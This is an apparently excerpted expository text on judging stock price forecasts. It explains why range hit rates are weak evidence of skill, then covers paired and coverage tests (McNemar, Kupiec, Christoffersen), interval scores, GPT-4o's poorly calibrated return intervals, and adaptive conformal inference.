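
### Hit rates on 467 stocks

Published research rarely uses the range hit rate, and no influential result appears to depend on it. In the largest example, *Variations on two-parameter families of forecasting functions*, Kahouadji (2022) forecast 100 daily prices for each of 467 S&P 500 companies and counted how many forecasts fell between the next day's low and high.

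Most of the forecasts added a recent average or median rate of change to the last close. The rate covered at most 46 days, and the exact number was whichever would have worked best recently. Kahouadji tried 72 versions, which differed in how they measured past errors and in whether the rate came from opening, closing or midpoint prices.

The 72 versions averaged between 69.7 and 71.7 hits per 100 days. The stock section has no last-price benchmark, so these scores do not show whether any version beat repeating the previous close. With an overnight share of 0.2, the formula gives the previous close 70.5 hits per 100 days.

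A smaller comparison of 30 stocks supports that estimate. When the forecasts started from the last open, one version averaged 46 hits. The formula gives 46.5% for the previous open at the same overnight share. Starting from the midpoint of the previous day's range gave 59 hits, and starting from the close gave 72. Changing the starting price therefore changed the score by about 25 points, compared with two points for switching among the 72 models.

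Kahouadji also picked the best of the 72 models for each stock after seeing the results, which raised the average to 75.3. This does not show that a forecaster could have scored 75. If any two models differed on about six days in 100, the best of 72 unrelated models would be expected to score about four points above average by luck.

The highest individual score was 89, for Nasdaq, the company that runs the exchange. The model that produced it had a mean score of 71.6 across stocks, with a standard deviation of 5.9. If its scores were normally distributed, the expected highest score among 467 stocks would be about 89.

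Most of the variation between stocks is also sampling error. Over 100 days, a hit rate of about 71% has a standard deviation of 4.5 points from chance alone. Differences of about 0.05 in the stocks' overnight shares could explain the remaining variation of about four points.

A related measure counts a forecast as correct if it comes within a fixed distance of the close. In *Reinforcement Learning for Stock Transactions*, written in 2018, Zhou, Stern and Laasri (2025) forecast Apple's next close with a linear regression and counted forecasts within 2% as correct. The regression was correct 75.52% of the time, which they first thought "quite good". But the regression had learned to repeat the current price, and when they then tested the last close itself as a forecast, that was correct 76.56% of the time.

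This score depends heavily on volatility, unlike the range hit rate. If returns are normally distributed, the last price is within 2% of the next close on 95% of days when the daily standard deviation is 1%, but on only 50% when it is 3%. The forecaster at least chooses the 2% limit in advance, whereas the daily range widens when prices move more.

### A weak measure of forecasting skill

A poor forecast can have almost the same range hit rate as a good one. The next table shows the effect of moving the forecast away from the last price in a direction unrelated to the actual change. It assumes a random walk with an overnight share of 0.2. Dollar amounts are for a $100 stock with a daily standard deviation of 1.5%.

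| Distance from the last price, in daily standard deviations | Distance in dollars | Range hit rate | R² against the last price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 70.5% | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.15 | 69.8% | −1% |
| 0.25 | 0.38 | 67% | −6% |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 57% | −25% |
| 1 | 1.50 | 31% | −100% |

An R² of −6% is bad for a one-day forecast, but it lowers the range hit rate by less than four percentage points. Over 250 trading days, a hit rate of 70% has a standard error of 2.9 points, so the difference could easily go undetected in a year of data.

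Besides counting filled gaps in SPY, TraderFeed counted how often the price returned to the average of the previous day's high, low and close. This average is an out-of-date price, yet it was inside the next day's range on 657 of 962 days, or 68%, compared with 72% for the previous close.

The range hit rate is just as insensitive to real skill. Suppose a model has a daily R² of 1%, which would be very valuable, and the part of the return it predicts arrives overnight. The variance of the unpredictable part of the overnight change then falls from 20% to 19% of the full day's variance, and the range hit rate rises from 70.5% to 71.1%.

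If the predicted change instead builds up evenly during the session, the model's hit rate differs from the last price's by less than 0.1 points, even though the model forecasts the close just as well as in the first case.

Detecting the 0.6-point gain in hit rate would take about 24 years of daily data. The model's forecasts typically differ from the last price by a tenth of a daily standard deviation, so on only about 6% of days does one of the two hit the range while the other misses. A test that uses only those days needs a total sample of about 6,100 trading days for an expected statistic of 2. The Diebold–Mariano test on squared errors needs 1,600 days, and a test of the correlation between forecasts and returns needs 400.

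### The likeliest price to touch is not always the expected close

The range hit rate can also favor a less accurate forecast of the close. It is highest for the price that the stock is most likely to touch during the session, which can differ from the expected close, the forecast with the smallest average squared error.

In the example where the predicted change builds up during the session, the price reaches its expected closing level only at the end of the day, so it has more chances to touch a level nearer to the last price. With an overnight share of 0.2 and a weak signal, the level most likely to be hit is a little less than halfway from the last price to the expected close. A forecaster who wanted a high hit rate would therefore understate the predicted move.

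The difference can be much larger before important news. Suppose a company will publish its results after the market closes, and its shares, now at $100, are equally likely to open the next day at $110 or $90. The change from open to close has a standard deviation of $1.50. The expected close is $100, but the price will almost certainly not touch $100 that day, so a $100 forecast has a hit rate of about zero. A $110 forecast has a hit rate of about 50%, because it equals the opening price half the time. Yet its RMSE is about $14.20, compared with $10.10 for the $100 forecast.

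The statistician Tilmann Gneiting argued in 2011 that anyone who asks for a point forecast should specify either the score they will use or the quantity they want, such as the mean or median. Otherwise, a forecaster can predict one quantity well and score poorly because the evaluator wanted another. A range hit rate is therefore the wrong score for choosing a forecast of tomorrow's close.

Analysts' price targets raise the same problem over a longer period. Bradshaw, Brown and Huang (2013), in *Do sell-side analysts exhibit differential target price forecasting ability?*, examined 12-month targets from 2000 to 2009. The share price met 64% of them at some time during the 12 months, but only 38% at the end. The average absolute error was 45%. Counting targets met at any time makes these forecasts look much more accurate than the average error does.

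### Mistakes that distort the count

The range hit rate is most misleading when the forecast uses the day's opening price. *Forecasting open-high-low-close data contained in candlestick chart* (2021) notes that the open and close must lie between the low and the high, so a "forecast" that repeats the day's open has a range hit rate of 100%.

If a model receives the opening price, its benchmark should be the 100% hit rate from repeating the open, not the 70% from repeating the previous close. Suppose a model with no skill forecasts a close 15 cents above or below the open of the $100 stock. With an overnight share of 0.2, it hits on about 91% of days, which is better than repeating the previous close but worse than repeating the open.

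True range, a common measure of volatility, causes a similar error. It extends the daily range to include the previous close when the stock trades above or below that price all day. For the invented stock on Thursday, the daily range runs from $100.90 to $102.80, while the true range starts at the previous close of $100.50. The last-price forecast therefore always falls inside the true range. A forecast 15 cents from the last price of the $100 stock would fall inside it on about 81% of days, compared with 70% for the ordinary range.

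The base rate also depends on which trading hours the data cover. If the recorded high and low include trading before the official open, much of the overnight change falls within the range. If only 2% of the variance is left outside it, the base rate rises to 91%. A hit rate based on extended trading hours therefore isn't comparable with one based on the regular session.

Adjusted prices can instead make the count too low. Many data providers reduce past closing prices to allow for later dividends but leave the open, high and low unadjusted. Suppose a stock closed at $100 and later dividends have lowered its adjusted close to $97. If the daily standard deviation is 1.5%, a last-price forecast of $97 is two standard deviations below the actual close and will fall inside the next day's unadjusted range only about 5% of the time. If only the benchmark uses adjusted closes, almost any model will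 appear to beat it.

Putting every price on the same scale fixes this. Robot Wealth's *revisiting overnight vs intraday equity returns* multiplies the open by the ratio of the adjusted close to the unadjusted close, and the same ratio works for the high and low.

Futures data have a related problem because each contract expires after a few months, so a long price series has to join several contracts. MyPivots notes that the next S&P 500 contract usually traded about 1.5 points below the expiring one. The series therefore contains a gap on the day of the switch, which no trader experienced. The gap affected only eight days in the MyPivots sample, but it would matter more for contracts that expire every month.

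### Comparing two forecasts day by day

A fair comparison counts the model and the last price on the same days and pairs the results. This invented example covers 250 days.

| | Last price hits | Last price misses |
|---|---|---|
| Model hits | 165 | 14 |
| Model misses | 11 | 60 |

The model hits on 179 days (71.6%) and the last price on 176 (70.4%). Both forecasts hit or both miss on 225 days, so only the other 25 days provide evidence about which has the higher hit rate.

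If the two forecasts are equally likely to hit, each of those 25 days is like a coin toss. The difference between the two counts then has a standard deviation of √25, or 5, and the test statistic is

z = (14 − 11) ÷ √(14 + 11) = 0.6.

This is McNemar's test, which Quinn McNemar published in 1947. A model with no advantage would win at least 14 of 25 such days about a third of the time. For a z above 2, the model would have to win at least 18. With 18 wins and the other 225 days unchanged, the hit rates would be 73.2% for the model and 68.8% for the last price.

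The difference between the two hit rates has a standard error of 2.0 points. Treating the rates as coming from separate samples would give 4.1 points, because that calculation leaves out the noise both forecasts share.

A researcher studying several stocks should add up the model's wins and losses for each date and then test the daily totals, because stocks move together.

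## Testing whether prediction intervals cover the outcome

A forecaster who can't tell whether tomorrow's close will be higher or lower than today's can still estimate how much the price is likely to move. An 80% prediction interval expresses that estimate. Unlike a range hit rate, its coverage has a target, since 80% of such intervals should contain the actual close.

### Building an interval around the last price

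The simplest way to build a prediction interval uses only the last price and an estimate of volatility. In a normal distribution, 80% of outcomes lie within 1.2816 standard deviations of the mean. For a $100 stock with a daily standard deviation of 1.5%, or $1.50, the one-day 80% interval is therefore $100 ± $1.92 (1.2816 × $1.50), or $98.08 to $101.92.

RiskMetrics, a method from the bank J.P. Morgan that Lopez (1998), in *Methods for Evaluating Value-at-Risk Estimates*, describes, estimates volatility by averaging past squared returns, with more weight on recent ones. Each day's variance estimate is 94% of the previous estimate plus 6% of the latest squared return:

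σ²ₜ₊₁ = 0.94σ²ₜ + 0.06r²ₜ.

If the stock falls 4% to $96, the new variance is 0.94 × 2.25 + 0.06 × 16 = 3.075 squared percentage points, and the standard deviation rises from 1.5% to 1.75%. The next interval runs from $93.84 to $98.16. It is 17% wider than the previous interval as a percentage of the price, but it is still centred on the last price, so the forecaster is not predicting a rebound or a further fall.

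This works because the size of price moves is much easier to predict than their direction. Lopez simulates returns whose volatility follows a similar rule and whose direction is random. No model can beat the last price on such a series, but the formula for the simulated volatility implies that the best forecast of the next squared return has an R² of about 9%. That figure understates how predictable volatility is, because a single squared return is a noisy measure of it and can be zero even when the stock swung wildly all day.

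A forecast that beat the last price would barely narrow the interval. Even a daily R² of 1% would narrow a $3.84-wide interval by only about 2 cents.

The multiplier of 1.2816 is right only if returns, divided by their volatility, are normally distributed. If they instead follow a fat-tailed t distribution with six degrees of freedom, an interval built from the correct standard deviation and the normal multiplier would contain about 83% of outcomes instead of 80%. A 99% interval built the same way would contain only 98%, missing twice as often as it should. To avoid this, a forecaster can divide each past return by that day's volatility estimate and use the 10th and 90th percentiles of the results as multipliers.

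### Forecasts of daily highs and lows

The daily range gives another estimate of volatility. Michael Parkinson's 1980 formula multiplies the range by about 0.6 to estimate the standard deviation of a session's return. The invented stock's range on Tuesday was 1.8% of its price, which implies a standard deviation of about 1.1%. An interval for the next close would also need to allow for the overnight change.

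*A High-Low Model of Daily Stock Price Ranges* (Cheung, Cheung and Wan, 2008) forecasts the daily ranges of eight stock indexes, including the FTSE 100, the Nikkei 225 and the Dow Jones, from January 2003 to June 2004. Its main model assumes that the daily high and low never drift far apart, so after a wide range it tends to forecast a lower high, a higher low or both. This model had significantly smaller squared errors than separate models of the high and the low. A simpler model that used only past ranges did slightly better still on six of the eight indexes, but for one-day forecasts the difference was significant only for the Nikkei.

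These two better models correctly predicted whether the next day's range would be wider or narrower 71% to 82% of the time. Cheung and colleagues compare this with 50%, but if each day's range were independent of the previous day's, always predicting a move back towards the median would be right 75% of the time. That prediction would be right about half the time after a typical range and almost always after an extreme one. For example, a range wider than 90% of all others would have a 90% chance of being followed by a narrower one.

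Cheung and colleagues also report that a random walk forecast did consistently worse than their other forecasts. This isn't evidence of predictable volatility either, because even if each day's range were independent of earlier ones, the long-run average would beat repeating yesterday's range. That average would be a better benchmark.

Caporin, Ranaldo and Santucci de Magistris (2011), in *On the Predictability of Stock Prices*, give more direct evidence that volatility is predictable. In daily data on the 30 Dow stocks from 2003 to 2010, the correlation between one day's range and the ranges of later days faded very slowly. They built this persistence into a model of the high and low, and tested it on 20 of the stocks over 251 trading days in 2009.

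The model's inputs included the overnight return, so Caporin and colleagues gave the benchmark the same information by shifting the previous day's high and low by the overnight change. The invented stock had a high of $101.30 and a low of $99.90 on Wednesday, and its price rose 70 cents overnight. The benchmark forecasts for Thursday are a high of $102.00 and a low of $100.60. The actual high was $102.80 and the actual low was $100.90.

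The model's squared error was significantly lower than this benchmark's for the highs of 10 of the 20 stocks and the lows of 15. Its absolute error was significantly lower for the highs of seven stocks and the lows of eight. The model also beat five-day and 22-day averages of past highs and lows for every stock.

The benchmark is easier to beat than it looks. It assumes that today's high will be as far above the open as yesterday's high was above the close. If the price follows a random walk with constant volatility, these two distances are unrelated and equally variable, so using the long-run average instead of yesterday's distance halves the squared error. This requires no model of how highs and lows interact. Caporin and colleagues do not compare their model with such a forecast.

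The benchmark is even weaker without an adjustment for the open. *Predictability of the Daily High and Low of the S&P 500 Index* (Jones, 2015) compared a regression that used the day's opening price with a forecast that repeated the previous day's high. The repeated high had more than 2.5 times the regression's squared error. On a random walk with an overnight share of 0.18, it would have about 2.6 times the squared error of a forecast that simply took the day's open and added the average distance from open to high.

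Forecasting highs and lows requires no skill at forecasting the close. On a random walk, the expected high is about 0.8 session standard deviations above the open, and the expected low is the same distance below. The close would fall between these two levels on only about 58% of days, so they don't form an 80% interval.

Caporin and colleagues also traded on their forecasts. One strategy bet on a reversal whenever the price moved further from the open than the predicted range. After a fee of $5 per transaction, it made money on 12 of the 20 stocks, compared with 11 for holding them. They emphasize that the strategy's returns were less volatile. Still, 12 out of 20 in a single year is weak evidence that the forecasts helped predict direction.

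### Kupiec's test of the hit count

To test an interval method, a researcher records whether each outcome fell inside its interval. If the intervals have correct 80% coverage, the expected number of hits over 250 days is 200, but the actual number will vary by chance. The standard test comes from Kupiec (1995), in *Techniques for verifying the accuracy of risk measurement models*. It compares how likely the result is under the stated coverage, p, with how likely it is under the observed hit rate, p̂. For x hits in n days, the likelihood-ratio statistic is

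LR = 2[x ln(p̂/p) + (n − x) ln((1 − p̂)/(1 − p))].

For 210 hits in 250 days, the hit rate is 84%, and

LR = 2[210 ln(0.84/0.80) + 40 ln(0.16/0.20)] = 2(10.246 − 8.926) = 2.64.

If the true coverage is 80%, the statistic exceeds 3.84 in about 5% of large samples. Since 2.64 is lower, the test does not reject 80% coverage. The same is true for any number of hits from 188 to 211, or hit rates from 75.2% to 84.4%.

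Passing the test with 250 days of data is weak evidence that the coverage is correct. Intervals with a true coverage of 76% would pass about 64% of the time with 250 days of data and 14% of the time with 1,000 days. For intervals with a true coverage of 84%, the pass rates would be about 60% and 9%.

Banks face a harder version of this problem. Their regulators check value at risk, the loss that a portfolio should exceed on only 1% of days. A correct model will average 2.5 such days, called exceptions, in every 250, so chance has a large effect on the count. Under the American rules that Lopez describes, up to four exceptions are acceptable, five to nine raise the bank's capital requirement by increasing amounts, and ten or more mark the model as inaccurate. The Basle Committee, which sets international standards for bank regulation, describes a grey area where the results alone are inconclusive.

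### Misses that come in runs

An interval method can have the right overall coverage and still cover too few outcomes in turbulent markets. Suppose a forecaster issues 80% intervals of the same width every day. They contain the outcome on 180 of 200 calm days (90%) but only 20 of 50 turbulent days (40%). The total is 200 hits in 250 days, exactly 80%, so Kupiec's statistic is zero despite the low coverage on turbulent days.

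Christoffersen (1998), in *Evaluating interval forecasts*, criticized most earlier work for testing only overall coverage, even when volatility clearly changed. Christoffersen's independence test checks whether a miss is more likely after another miss. The result depends on the order of the days, which the totals alone do not give. If the 50 turbulent days come one after another, typical counts are:

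| | Hit the next day | Miss the next day |
|---|---|---|
| After a hit | 169 | 30 |
| After a miss | 30 | 20 |

The chance of a miss is 15% after a hit (30 out of 199) and 40% after a miss (20 out of 50). Overall, 50 of the 249 next-day outcomes are misses, or 20.1%. The test compares the likelihood of the data under two separate miss rates with their likelihood under one common rate:

LR = 2[169 ln(0.849/0.799) + 30 ln(0.151/0.201) + 30 ln(0.600/0.799) + 20 ln(0.400/0.201)] = 13.7.

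The independence statistic is 13.7, far above the 5% threshold of 3.84, so the test rejects independence. The conditional coverage test adds this statistic to Kupiec's, which is 0 here, so the total is also 13.7. Its 5% threshold is higher, at 5.99, because it tests two properties at once.

If the turbulent days were scattered at random through the year, a miss would be almost no help in predicting whether the next day would also be a miss, and the intervals would usually pass both tests. A researcher could still find the problem by running Kupiec's test on each group separately. The statistic is 14.7 for the calm days and 38.2 for the turbulent ones.

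The researcher must group days using only information available before each forecast, such as the previous day's volatility estimate or a scheduled earnings announcement. Sorting days by the size of the move that followed makes even perfect intervals appear to fail on turbulent days, because large moves are the ones that fall outside them.

Lopez measured how often the tests detect faulty models. He simulated 250 days of returns with changing volatility, repeated this 1,000 times, and tested several wrong models' forecasts of the loss that should be exceeded on only 1% of days.

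| Wrong model | Rejected by Kupiec's test | Rejected by the conditional coverage test |
|---|---|---|
| Constant volatility, set too low | 52.3% | 56.3% |
| Constant volatility, correct on average | 21.4% | 25.4% |
| RiskMetrics average | 5.1% | 6.7% |
| Percentile of the last 500 returns | 23.2% | 33.1% |
| Correct changes in volatility, but tails too fat | 81.7% | 91.6% |

The tests rejected the RiskMetrics average about as often as they would reject a correct model, but this matters little because its volatility estimates were close to the true ones. The second row is more worrying because that model did not account for changes in volatility at all, yet it passed the conditional coverage test three times in four. Christoffersen and Pelletier (2003) also describe the 1998 tests as having little power in samples of realistic size. 80% intervals produce more misses, so these percentages don't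 apply directly to tests of them.

### Scoring width as well as coverage

A forecaster can match the target coverage with useless intervals. Suppose the target is 80%, and the forecaster issues an unbounded interval on 80% of days and an empty one on the rest. The outcome falls inside every unbounded interval and no empty one, so the coverage is exactly 80%. If the forecaster chooses the days at random, the misses will usually pass the independence test as well.

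Scoring the width along with the misses prevents this. For an interval from l to u with a stated coverage of 1 − α, and an outcome x, the interval score is

S = (u − l) + (2/α) × (distance by which x falls outside the interval).

The distance is zero if the outcome is inside the interval, and a lower score is better. For an 80% interval, α is 0.2 and the penalty is 10 times the distance. If the interval is [98, 102] and the outcome is 103, the score is 4 + 10 × 1 = 14. The wider interval [95, 105] contains the outcome and scores 10. If the outcome had been 101, the narrower interval would have scored 4 and the wider one 10. A researcher therefore compares average scores over many days, and can apply the Diebold–Mariano test to the daily differences.

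The penalty of 2/α gives the correct interval the lowest expected score. Suppose the forecaster raises the upper end of an 80% interval by 1 cent. This adds 1 cent to the score every day and cuts the penalty by 10 cents on days when the outcome is above the interval. The change lowers the average score only if such days occur more than 10% of the time. The same reasoning applies to the lower end, so the expected score is lowest when the outcome has a 10% chance of falling above the interval and a 10% chance of falling below it.

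Statisticians call a score with this property proper. Gneiting and Raftery (2005) explain in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* that forecasters judged by a proper score do best, on average, by issuing the forecast they believe. Their paper treats higher scores as better, whereas most recent work treats lower scores as better, according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025). Readers comparing studies need to check which convention each one uses.

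The next table applies the score to the calm and turbulent days. It assumes that price changes are normally distributed, with a standard deviation of $1.00 on calm days. On turbulent days, the standard deviation must then be $3.14 for the fixed interval to have 40% coverage.

| Method | Coverage on calm days | Coverage on turbulent days | Average width | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same width every day | 90% | 40% | $3.29 | 6.01 |
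| Width adjusted to volatility | 80% | 80% | $3.66 | 5.01 |

Both methods have 80% coverage overall, and the fixed intervals are narrower on average. But the adjusted intervals score 17% better because they avoid large misses on volatile days. Both are centred on the last price, so the improvement comes entirely from adjusting the width for volatility.

### Intervals from a language model

Chen, Green and colleagues (2025), in *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns*, tested the intervals of GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI language model that newer models now outperform. They drew 500 combinations of stock and month at random from 1926 to 2023. For each one, they gave GPT-4o the previous ten years of monthly returns and asked for the next month's expected return and the low and high ends of an 80% interval. They withheld the company's identity to guard against hindsight. GPT-4o gave a usable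 answer in 485 cases.

The benchmark was the interval between the 10th and 90th percentiles of the same ten years of returns.

| | GPT-4o | Past percentiles |
|---|---|---|
| Average width, in percentage points | 21.1 | 24.8 |
| Coverage | 69.3% | 78.0% |

Kupiec's statistic is about 31 for GPT-4o's intervals, so chance is very unlikely to explain their low coverage. It is about 1.3 for the intervals based on past percentiles, which is consistent with 80% coverage. The percentile intervals were therefore better calibrated than GPT-4o's, though they can be calculated in a spreadsheet.

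Most of the excess misses were returns above the interval. The return was above GPT-4o's interval in 19.3% of cases and below it in 11.4%, when each figure should have been 10%. Individual stocks occasionally make very large monthly gains, and the model's upper limits were too low to allow for them. Yet its forecasts of the average return were too high, at 2.0% a month, compared with 1.38% in its input data.

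Chen and colleagues tried four changes to the prompt: telling the model to think step by step, to apply a suitable statistical model, or to avoid human biases, and giving it advice based on research into how people misjudge returns. In every version, the upper limit stayed well below the 90th percentile of past returns. Asking for the probability of each range of returns, instead of an interval, didn't remove the optimism either.

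The size of the shortfall is uncertain. In a February 2025 draft, Chen and colleagues found coverage of 76.9% for GPT-4o, against 79.0% for past percentiles, across 10,000 combinations of stock and month. The later figure of 69.3% has a standard error of about 2.1 points, so sampling error alone is unlikely to explain the difference between the drafts, though a change in the prompt or model might. In both drafts, the model's intervals covered the outcome too rarely, and past percentiles did better.

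People can do much worse. Chen and colleagues cite a survey in which chief financial officers gave 80% intervals for stock market returns, and only 36% of those intervals contained the outcome.

These are monthly forecasts, so they don't show how well GPT-4o would judge the next day's volatility. Chen and colleagues also tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only on the direction of the market.

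### Intervals that adjust after each miss

If a method's 80% intervals keep covering only 70% of outcomes, a forecaster can correct them without knowing why. Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès published a way to do this automatically in 2021, called adaptive conformal inference. The forecaster keeps a working miss rate, αₜ, and builds each day's interval as if that were the target. After each outcome, the forecaster updates it:

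αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(0.2 − missₜ).

Here missₜ is 1 if the outcome fell outside the interval and 0 otherwise, and γ sets the speed of adjustment. With γ = 0.05 and a working rate that starts at 0.20, a miss lowers the rate to 0.16, so the target coverage for the next interval is 84%. A hit instead raises the rate from 0.20 to 0.21, for a target of 79%. For the $100 stock with a standard deviation of 1.5%, the interval would extend $2.11 to each side of the last price after a miss and $1.88 after a hit. Four hits offset one miss, so the working rate settles only when about one outcome in five is a miss.

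The method comes with a guarantee that holds for any sequence of prices, even if the volatility model is wrong. Adding up the updates over T days shows that the actual miss rate differs from 20% by exactly

(α₁ − αₜ₊₁) ÷ (γT), where t = T.

If the working rate falls to zero or below, the forecaster issues an infinitely wide interval, which always contains the outcome. If it rises to one or above, the interval is empty and always misses. These rules keep the working rate between −γ and 1 + γ, so the difference shrinks towards zero as T grows.

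Over a year of 250 trading days, the guarantee can be weak. With γ = 0.05, coverage must be within 6.8 percentage points of 80%. With γ = 0.005, the bound is 64 points, which is too loose to be useful, although actual coverage will usually be much closer to 80%. A larger γ tightens the guarantee but makes the interval width vary more from day to day.

The guarantee also applies only to average coverage over the long run. It does not ensure that coverage will be 80% tomorrow or during a crash, or that the intervals will be narrow. A forecaster who gives limitless intervals 80% of the time and empty ones otherwise has the same long-run coverage.

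Suppose the forecaster in the earlier example ignores volatility and relies entirely on the adjustment, with γ = 0.05. When the turbulent days begin and the standard deviation jumps from $1.00 to $3.14, the first interval has only about a 32% chance of covering the outcome. The working rate then falls by about 0.02 a day and reaches zero after roughly eleven trading days, when the forecaster issues an infinitely wide interval. Starting from a volatility estimate such as the RiskMetrics average would widen the intervals sooner and leave less for the adjustment to correct.

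In later work, Gibbs and Candès run several values of γ at once and give more weight to those that have worked well recently. The forecaster then doesn't have to choose one adjustment speed for both calm and turbulent markets, but the first large move after a calm period can still fall outside the interval.
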